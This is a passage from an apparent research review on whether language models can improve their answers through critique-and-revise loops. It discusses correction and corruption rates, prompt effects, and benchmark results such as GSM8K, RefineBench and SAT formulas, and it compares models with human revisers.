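| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 0.838 | 0.674 |
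| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 0.346 | 0.852 |

Llama 3.2 spoiled 27.2% of its right answers when Mistral helped. From its initial accuracy of 0.838, it would have had to correct about 141% of its wrong answers to break even, so even correcting all of them would not have prevented a loss. The different starting accuracies explain only part of the contrast, because reversing the roles changed both the correction rate and the spoiling rate. The rates in the second row would have produced a gain of about eight points even from a start of 0.838. The rates probably changed because the answering model often followed the solution it received. Mistral's final accuracy was close to what Llama 3.2 achieved alone. Neither model criticised anything, so this was not a critique-and-revise loop, but a reviser that trusts a weak critic could fail in the same way.

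Reitich also tested revision on code. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. When the model revised those passing programs, 28 stopped working. When it revised them with added helper material from Mistral, 100 stopped working, which raised the corruption rate from 7.8% to 28.0%. The comparison left out the 603 programs that had failed from the start, so it does not establish that the helper was harmful overall. Repairing an extra 72 of those, about 12%, would have offset the additional damage.

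### How stable the rates are

A model's corruption rate can vary with the task. In Yang and colleagues' earlier measurements, GPT-4 Turbo spoiled 3.2% of its right answers on GSM8K but 12.2% on yes-or-no reading questions. The form of the question probably matters, because changing a yes-or-no answer always repairs a wrong one or spoils a right one, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can change and still be wrong. A model that switched its yes-or-no answers at random would have equal repair and corruption rates and an accuracy limit of 50%.

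Prompts change the rates too. Asking Llama3-8B the GSM8K questions again gave a correction rate of 44.9% and a corruption rate of 8.3%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the correction rate only to 47.9% but the corruption rate to 22.3%. By the identity, accuracy then falls by two points instead of rising by seven. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the rates to 32.9% and 6.5%, for a gain of about five points. Zhang compared five prompts on yes-or-no questions across 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forcefully a prompt told the models to switch answers, the more the spoiled answers outnumbered the repaired ones.

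The information available to the reviser also affects how many correct answers it spoils. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) examined a model that corrected its own transcripts of speech in three collections of recordings. Working from the text alone, the model introduced errors into 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the transcripts that had none. In one case it changed "loss of hair", which was right, to "loss of hearing". When it had the recording as well, the figures were 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%, although the prompts also differed. The recording made the model more cautious in general, so it repaired slightly fewer errors too.

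The order of the options can also affect the results. Reitich had a judge choose among four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the list raised the estimated correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. The judge tended to choose the first option, so before the shuffling it had kept some correct answers because of their position.

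The correction rate is also likely to fall from round to round, because the easy mistakes get fixed first. Suppose that half of 100 wrong answers have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The first round repairs 20 of the 100, or 20%. The second repairs 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the third about 11% of the remainder, though the model has not changed. In *KOR-Bench* (2024), a test of reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge, most of the benefit of up to five rounds of self-correction came in the first two. This fits the pattern but is weak evidence on its own, because gains also shrink when the rates are constant. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B.

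Because questions differ, one pair of rates for a whole set can mislead. Reitich estimated rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict results on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When they all came from one level, the error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. The overall rates had worked on the original mix partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Someone who measures a loop on an easy benchmark and then uses it on harder questions could therefore misjudge the size or even the direction of its effect. Separate rates, however, leave less data for each estimate. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate rates for individual questions, found them too unstable, and went back to averages for each dataset.

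### Why the arithmetic does not give the cause

The identity shows how much damage a loop did, but different processes can produce the same two rates. In a simple loop, a wrong answer becomes right only if the critic flags it and the reviser then gets it right, so the correction rate is the product of those two chances. If the critic catches 80% of mistakes and the reviser fixes 25% of those, the correction rate is 20%, and the loop needs a better reviser. A loop whose critic catches 25% of mistakes and whose reviser fixes 80% of those has the same correction rate but needs a better critic.

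A corruption rate can also be low because the loop keeps answers by default, not because the model judges them well. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before revision and the same 533 afterwards. The loop replaced an answer only when the model's output clearly called for a change. The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and the loop kept another 432 by default.

Some changes in accuracy may not involve the model's reasoning. A scoring program marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer, so a response that breaks off too early is counted as repaired if the revision includes the correct answer. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated these cases from real changes of answer, mostly in small models. Revision seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by 5.3 points with one set of prompts and length limits, but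 to raise it by 8.0 with another. When they forced the model to end each text from the second set-up with a single letter, the gain became a loss of 0.3. For a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, a gain of 14.5 points shrank to 5.3, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the remainder was a real improvement or a result of asking for the answer again.

The 25.5 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained on GSM8K may have a similar explanation. Its initial accuracy was 17.4%, far below the 71.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for its predecessor, Llama3-8B, on the same benchmark. Some of its 381 repairs may have been answers that the scoring program could not read the first time. Or the first prompt may have left the model too little room to work out the problem, so the revision was its first proper attempt.

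## Before-and-after tests on tasks with known answers

When a task has an answer key, researchers can test a critique-and-revise loop by scoring the answers before and after it runs. They have found both gains and losses this way. Many of the gains shrink or become hard to interpret once the first answers are generated with a fair prompt and the comparison method gets as many attempts as the loop.

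### The first negative results

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023, on models that have long been superseded. In each round, they asked the model to review its answer and then answer again with the review in its context. The last column gives the results when they used the answer key to decide which answers to revise. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answers | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
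|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, questions that combine several facts | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

GPT-4's first drop on GSM8K, from 191 right answers to 183, could be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed. If the model spoiled 17 right answers and corrected nine wrong ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. If it spoiled eight and corrected none, that probability falls below 1%. The overall pattern is more convincing, because Huang and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and test, and self-correction did not beat the first answers in any of them.

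GPT-3.5's sharp drop on the commonsense questions probably has a more specific cause. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and the prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which may have pushed it towards another option. The prompt's wording affected other models too. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K after one round with one prompt, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. That second prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by half a point. None of the prompts raised scores.

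GPT-4 fixed four of its nine mistakes on GSM8K when the answer key was used to keep its right answers from being changed. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that newer models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers when told only whether their first answer was right, and that much of the gain came from keeping those answers.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a good prompt already gets the model's best answer, so asking for a review adds no useful information and may pull the model away from that answer. This is plausible for questions the model answers from memory, but less convincing for long calculations, where the model can make a slip it would not repeat on a second attempt.

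### When self-correction should work

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that studies often had not started from the best answers their models could give. Some of Self-Refine's first-draft prompts contained worked examples with the wrong labels, while its revision prompts were correct. Studies of harmful text often asked for harmless text only at the revision stage. One system, RARR, searched the web to correct its answers but not to write them. Such a system may still be useful, but its gains don't show that revising an answer is better than searching before writing it.

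After setting aside these cases and those that used an answer key, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. They did find that revision works when checking is much easier than answering. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name as a separate question. Revision also works when the model gets reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training on feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

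They left open whether loops beat other ways of using the same amount of computation, because few studies had made the comparison.

### Spending the same effort on new attempts

The usual alternative is voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. This was only indirect evidence about Self-Refine, because Self-Refine has one model revise its own answer rather than several copies debate.

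*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) directly compared seven methods with voting, using three small Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. It compared each method's accuracy with that of voting when both generated the same amount of text, including critiques. None of the seven reliably beat voting. Methods in which the model inspected its own work scored below voting in all 18 comparisons, ten of them reliably so, although only two remained significant after a correction for making 36 comparisons. With the largest model (7 billion parameters), Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion, a similar method, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

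In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer and, if the answer seems wrong, reflects in writing and tries again. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so the published version of Reflexion never revised any of them. That version scored well for the compute it used because it made only one attempt at each question. Mirzaei therefore also ran the version that always revises, which is the one that did worse than voting.

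Two other studies seem to contradict these results. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), models wrote eight solutions to each problem, put each through four rounds of criticism and revision, and then took a vote. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0%, against 29.4% for voting on eight unrevised solutions. However, each round took three model calls per solution, so the loop used 104 calls per problem and voting used eight. Accuracy was still 55.6% when the criticism was removed and the rest of the loop kept, so most of the gain over voting came from rewriting the solutions repeatedly.

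Sharma and Chopra (2025) did match the budgets in *The Sequential Edge*, comparing independent attempts with a sequence in which each attempt built on the earlier ones. The sequence did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest difference was 76.7% to 30.0%, for Qwen3-235B on difficult competition mathematics problems. The limit of 4,096 tokens (text fragments) per attempt may explain much of the sequence's advantage, because a model that reaches the limit can continue its work in the next attempt instead of starting again. For most of the models, the advantage was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, which probably need less working. The experiment shows that building on earlier work can help, but it doesn't separate correcting a mistake from finishing an incomplete solution.

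### Broader benchmarks and their first answers

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) judge the methods favourably overall. The table shows the average accuracy of the first answers and how many percentage points it changed under four methods. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

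| | Commonsense | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 80.0% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | −1.9 | +5.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Self-Refine | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 |
| Reflexion without tools | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 |
| Reflexion with tools | +2.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 | +8.3 |

The two rows for Reflexion support Kamoi and colleagues' point about external feedback. The largest gain, on GPQA, is doubtful. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the first answers scored below that on average. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the first scores, such as a poor prompt or answers the scoring program could not parse. On GSM8K, asking once for step-by-step reasoning helped as much as Self-Refine.

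Tie and colleagues also measured correction and corruption rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked drafts from several models by writing questions about them and then answering those questions. On questions that combine several facts, it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Its own first answers to these questions were 88.3% right, so if the same rates applied to them, revision would add only 0.2 percentage points. On GPQA, it corrected 31.6% of the wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of the right ones, but its own first answers were only 32.3% right, so those rates would add about 19 points. A loop can therefore produce a much larger gain on a test where it corrects a smaller share of the wrong answers.

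CorrectBench also helps explain the large gain that Zhang reported for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Revision raised the model's accuracy to 43.0%, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for the same model without revision, so the gain only partly made up for a low starting score.

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 for yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 for GSM8K and 9 of 26 for questions about cause and correlation. These results are less negative than those of Huang and colleagues, though some of the gains may reflect poor first answers.

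Poor first answers include ones that the scoring program cannot read, and Chen and colleagues measured how much these contribute to changes in accuracy. In the 12 tests where a substantial share of answers was unreadable, changes in readability generally accounted for more of the change in accuracy than changes to the answers themselves. In five tests of two much larger models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, but among the readable answers, revision corrected exactly as many as it made wrong. The tests of the larger models had limited statistical power, and an answer that becomes readable may also have changed. Even so, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of self-correction unless the researchers also report how many first answers the program could read.

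### Revision with and without the marking criteria

Models have also become better at checking their work before they answer, which could leave fewer errors for a loop to correct. Tie and colleagues found only small gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models, including many reasoning models, on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law. Because many of the problems call for essays, they gave each problem a checklist, averaging about ten yes-or-no criteria, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against it. An answer passed only if it met every criterion.

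Each model had five turns, counting the first answer. Models without guidance had to decide for themselves what to change and when to stop, while models with guidance were told which criteria their last answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
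| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Unguided revision changed the proprietary reasoning models' pass rates by −0.8 to +2.6 points. Unlike GPT-4 on GSM8K, these models had plenty of room to improve, but they improved little if at all. They are about a year old or more, so current models may do better.

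The guided feedback was close to oracle feedback, because it came from the same checklist that was used to mark the answers. The results show that strong models can carry out specific corrections, but not that ordinary comments from a teacher or colleague would bring those models near 98%. The small Llama model often failed even with this help.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist when asking for revisions, without marking which criteria the answer had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%, up from 4.6% without the list. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs revising. That may be partly true, but a model can also miss a requirement because the prompt never stated it. Putting the checklist in the first prompt, much as Huang and colleagues did with the concept-covering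 task, would help separate these explanations.

The unguided results were weak, with some exceptions. On law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench as a whole but improved clearly on a set of competition mathematics problems. Sometimes the model hardly made a second attempt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after the first turn, and in one example it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent.

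### Logic formulas, expert questions and word games

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for self-correction in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five models on six benchmarks without external feedback, choosing tasks where they expected a second look to help.

The SAT benchmark consists of logic formulas. A formula might require "x₁ or not x₂" and also "x₂ or x₃", and the model has to make each variable true or false so that every such clause holds. Finding a solution can take a long search when there are many variables, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, some with open answers and some with multiple choice. Stav and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The other three benchmarks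 are the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

The table gives results before and after revision. The first four rows show the percentage of right answers, and the rows for games show each game's own score. The Gemini Pro column combines two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the remaining tests.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
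|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Extra Hard, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
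| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all items.

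Elsewhere, models spoiled up to 13.25% of all items, the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Only 35% of Haiku's first answers there were right, so its corruption rate was higher, at 13.25/35, or about 38%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku got 11% of items right at first and spoiled 8.5 of those 11 points, a corruption rate of 77%. Its accuracy still rose, because 89% of its first answers were wrong and it repaired enough of them to add 11 points. If the questions had five options each, guessing would score 20%, so even careless changes would tend to raise accuracy from 11%.

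In Codenames, a clue-giver uses a one-word clue to point a partner towards several target words and away from others. Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell after revision. Stav and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive revision. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved significantly, so a high revision rate does not necessarily mean the revisions are bad. Haiku may have been worse at choosing replacements.

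The gains may also depend partly on the prompts. For the open questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and asked for an exact short answer. The revision prompt told it to go straight to the reasoning and then the answer. Stav and colleagues checked that the later prompts added no information about the task, but asking a model to reason can help even without new information. That effect would also make the gains larger on tasks that need more reasoning.

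The SAT result looks more robust, since the first prompt already asked the model to analyse the formula. However, the second prompt told it to check every clause, and Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with several new attempts using the same amount of compute. A short program could check the clauses perfectly, so generating several solutions and keeping one that passes might work as well as revision, or better.

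### Verifiability and room for improvement

Stav and colleagues then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each of the 23 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, from 1 to 100, on how much reasoning it needed and how easy its answers were to verify. The gains are averages across the five models, in percentage points.

| Sub-task | Reasoning | Verifiability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (deducing who has what from clues) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
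| Arithmetic with times and dates | 60 | 66 | +12.7 |
| Counting objects | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Recommending films | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

The average gain rose with both reasoning demand (ρ = 0.54) and verifiability (ρ = 0.65). The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with verifiability was significant for only three of the five individual models, and the correlation with reasoning demand for only two. The two judges agreed closely, but both are language models and can make the same mistakes in judging what is easy to check.

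Differences in room for improvement don't seem to explain the pattern. Across the 23 sub-tasks, first-answer accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain (ρ = 0.05), though so few sub-tasks can't rule out a moderate relationship. Claude Haiku's results are clearer evidence. It gained 18 points on SAT, where it started at 75.6%, but lost half a point on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, where it started at 35.0% and had much more room to improve.

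Room for improvement does matter in other comparisons. Gemini Pro could have gained at most three points on SAT, and Haiku's gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on having so many wrong answers to change. Verifiability probably affects both the correction rate and the corruption rate, since a model that can check an answer can use the result to decide whether to keep or replace it.

### Complexity in people and in models

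These results seem to be the opposite of what Kluger and DeNisi found in people, which was that feedback helped much less on complex tasks. Neither finding is very secure, because the one for people was only marginally significant, and the one for models rests on 23 sub-tasks and may partly reflect the prompts. There are also good reasons to doubt that the two findings concern the same thing.

A task can be complex because it has many steps, because it is unfamiliar, or because it is hard to tell whether one has done it well. The ratings by Stav and colleagues partly separate the first and last of these properties, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly related (ρ = 0.19). A zebra puzzle takes many steps, but a solver can check a finished solution against the clues. Managing employees may take as much thought and offer no such check. A single measure of complexity would group the two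 tasks together, although self-correction is much more likely to help with the puzzle.

The treatments also differ, since the people in Kluger and DeNisi's studies received outside feedback, whereas Stav and colleagues only gave the models another chance to work on the same problem. The closest human equivalent is extra time at the end of an exam, which should help most on long problems whose answers the student can check. Kluger and DeNisi attribute the human result to a shortage of mental resources. That explanation would not predict smaller gains for models on harder problems, because a second round gives a model more computation.

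RefineBench is closer to the human studies because its guided models received outside comments, but those comments listed exactly which marking criteria each answer had failed. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same puzzles at several levels of difficulty, let everyone revise, and provide comments to only half of each group.

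## Experiments that locate the failing step

Scores from before and after a revision show whether a loop failed, but not at which step. Revision takes four steps: noticing an error, describing it, repairing it, and leaving the rest of the draft intact. Noticing includes recognising when a draft has no errors. A model can fail at one step and still succeed at a later one, as GPT-3.5 did in the gift-bag problem when it described its mistake wrongly but repaired it anyway.

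Researchers can isolate a step by controlling some of the others. For example, if a program supplies complete and correct comments, any remaining failure means the model didn't fix the draft's errors or changed parts that were already right.

### The same task for people and models

For *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Yefan Tao and colleagues gave five models and a group of crowdworkers without special expertise the same two-pass task. Each answered a question, then saw it again with the earlier answer and decided whether to keep that answer. They got no other information on the second pass, so the experiment tests noticing and repairing errors together.

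The first of three tasks was to guess a film review's rating, from 1 to 10, from its text. In MalAlgoQA, the task was to pick which of four explanations accounted for a given answer to a mathematics question. In TISER, it was to answer questions about the order of events. The table gives results for the first and second pass.

| | Film reviews (mean squared error, lower is better) | MalAlgoQA (% right) | TISER (% right) |
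|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |

People improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at rating film reviews. But people started with larger errors on the reviews than any model and finished about where the models did. People may have improved partly because they were careless the first time.

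The wording of the second prompt explains part of the models' loss. The prompt attributed the earlier rating to another annotator and had the model agree or disagree, which may encourage disagreement. When Tao and colleagues asked the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less, and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

A second pass might also differ from the first by chance, so Tao and colleagues compared it with a fresh attempt in which the model did not see its earlier answer. They ran each version ten times. On film reviews, all five models did reliably worse when they saw their earlier rating. On the other two tasks, seeing the earlier answer mostly made no difference, although Claude lost 2.0 points on MalAlgoQA and gained 1.8 on TISER. Tao and colleagues write that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt, but the TISER gain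 was significant by their own test.

Two newer models, tested only on MalAlgoQA, also got slightly worse. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses fit the earlier pattern on that task, but they don't show whether newer models would still get worse at rating films.

### Measuring information

Tao and colleagues express these changes as gains or losses of information. If a model gives the right answer in a share p₁ of its runs on the first pass and p₂ on the second, the gain in bits is:

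ΔI = log₂(p₂/p₁)

Going from five right answers in ten runs to eight gains 0.68 bits, and going from eight to five loses the same amount. For film ratings, where a close guess is better than a distant one, the formula is ½ log₂(MSE₁/MSE₂), where MSE is mean squared error. By this formula, people gained 0.14 bits and Claude lost 0.18.

The measure puts different tasks on one scale, but as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, it is only the accuracy or error in another form, so it adds no evidence of its own. It also isn't quite the conditional mutual information in their theory, which can never be negative, whereas the measured values often are.

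### Noticing without repairing

On MalAlgoQA, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they detected many of their errors. On film reviews, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Even a ratio of 3 can be too low to help. GPT-4o had about four right answers for every wrong one, so with a ratio of 3 it would revise more right answers than wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues tested repairing separately from noticing by telling each model whether its MalAlgoQA answer was right, without revealing the correct option. A model that dropped a wrong answer and guessed among the other three would repair 33.3% of its mistakes on average. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama repaired only about 17%, so they were weak at repairing even when they didn't have to notice the mistake. They must often have kept the answer they had just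 been told was wrong or switched to another tempting wrong answer.

Poor first answers don't explain the failures either. People who revised a model's answers seldom made them worse on balance, while models usually worsened each other's film ratings. Models tended to improve people's ratings, but those had more error to remove.

### Whether a second pass needs new information

Tao and colleagues conclude that a second pass without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer. This is true of an ideal reasoner, because a first answer derived from the question alone gives it no new information.

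Models are not ideal reasoners, however. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, so in this sense the suggestion "83 × 97" adds no information, but it is still very useful because multiplying two numbers is much easier than factoring their product. The gains that Stav and colleagues found on logic formulas probably arose in the same way, since the model got no new facts, only a candidate to check and more computation to check it with.

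Mathematical proofs provide another counterexample. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to write proofs and to find flaws in them. On 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved substantially as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight, although its only feedback was its own criticism. The size of the gain is uncertain because the grader was a version of the verifier that had supplied the training signal, and later attempts gave the model more room to write. But in a larger search, the model criticised and rewrote many proofs in parallel, and human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

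The claim therefore holds better for film ratings than for proofs. A review does not determine the rating its author gave, so rereading it does not provide a way to check a proposed rating.

### Errors that models miss

A model may be able to recognise an error and still overlook it in its own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same errors either in the model's own output or in text from an outside source, such as a user. Because the errors were the same, the comparison isolates the step of noticing them. On average, 14 open models missed roughly 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, missed 41.4%.

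*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. So the models mostly had the knowledge they needed, but they needed a cue in the text to use it. A loop that presents the draft as someone else's work may avoid part of the problem.

Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in their proof writer before they trained it to criticise itself. It tended to label its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve the proofs when given the verifier's comments, which again suggests that the failing step is noticing the flaws.

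### Errors that critics invent

Critics also report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and asked whether each program met the task description. They varied only how much the model had to write. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that the models rejected on HumanEval, one of three sets of tasks.

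| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

The prompts asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation probably didn't change it. More likely, asking for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. This is a problem for critique-and-revise loops, which usually ask the critic for a fix.

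The longer prompts did catch more faults. GPT-4o accepted four faulty HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain and fix, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. How much harm these extra rejections do depends on how many drafts are already correct. If 900 of 1,000 programs were correct, GPT-4o's rates with the longest prompt would lead it to flag all 100 faulty programs and 659 correct ones, so only about 13% of the programs it flagged would be faulty.

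Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that was not in the description, and in 11.7%, it misread the description. In another 13.2%, it reported a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most". Complaints about style or speed were rare.

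Models vary considerably in how often they call correct work defective. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested models on 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B called 47% of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33% and o3-mini none, but with so few queries the differences were not statistically significant. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), which tests models that operate other software, found that weaker models tended to call correct steps errors. The models handled real errors better when the software returned an error message than when they had chosen the wrong tool but used it correctly, which produces no message.

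A criticism that is missing from the reference list isn't always false, though. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations in scientific papers. Its designers checked 100 criticisms that matched nothing on the list and judged 67% of them valid or plausible, many because they were more specific than the list. Only 13% were plainly incorrect. The designers may have been generous, since they were judging their own system. This problem is smaller for programs that pass a set of tests, but a short description of a program can also be read in more than one way.

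### Describing an error

There is less evidence on describing errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models on harder school mathematics problems. To measure noticing, Li asked the models whether each wrong solution was correct. In separate tests, the models revised their wrong solutions with and without a hint about where the error was. The hints came from the models themselves.

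| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

For GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, the model's own description of the error made repair less likely, presumably because it often pointed to the wrong place. DeepSeek repaired eight solutions with hints and five without, which doesn't fit Li's statement that hints hurt all three models, but the difference is too small to show that hints helped. The column for noticing errors is also hard to interpret because it covers only wrong solutions, so a critic that rejected everything would score 100%.

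Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many solutions as it had identified as wrong. It may have solved some of the problems again and avoided the mistake by luck. But reasoning models can also correct an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found cases where the model reached the right answer without stating that something had gone wrong. A model can therefore detect more errors than it mentions in its written critique.

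### Damage to what was already right

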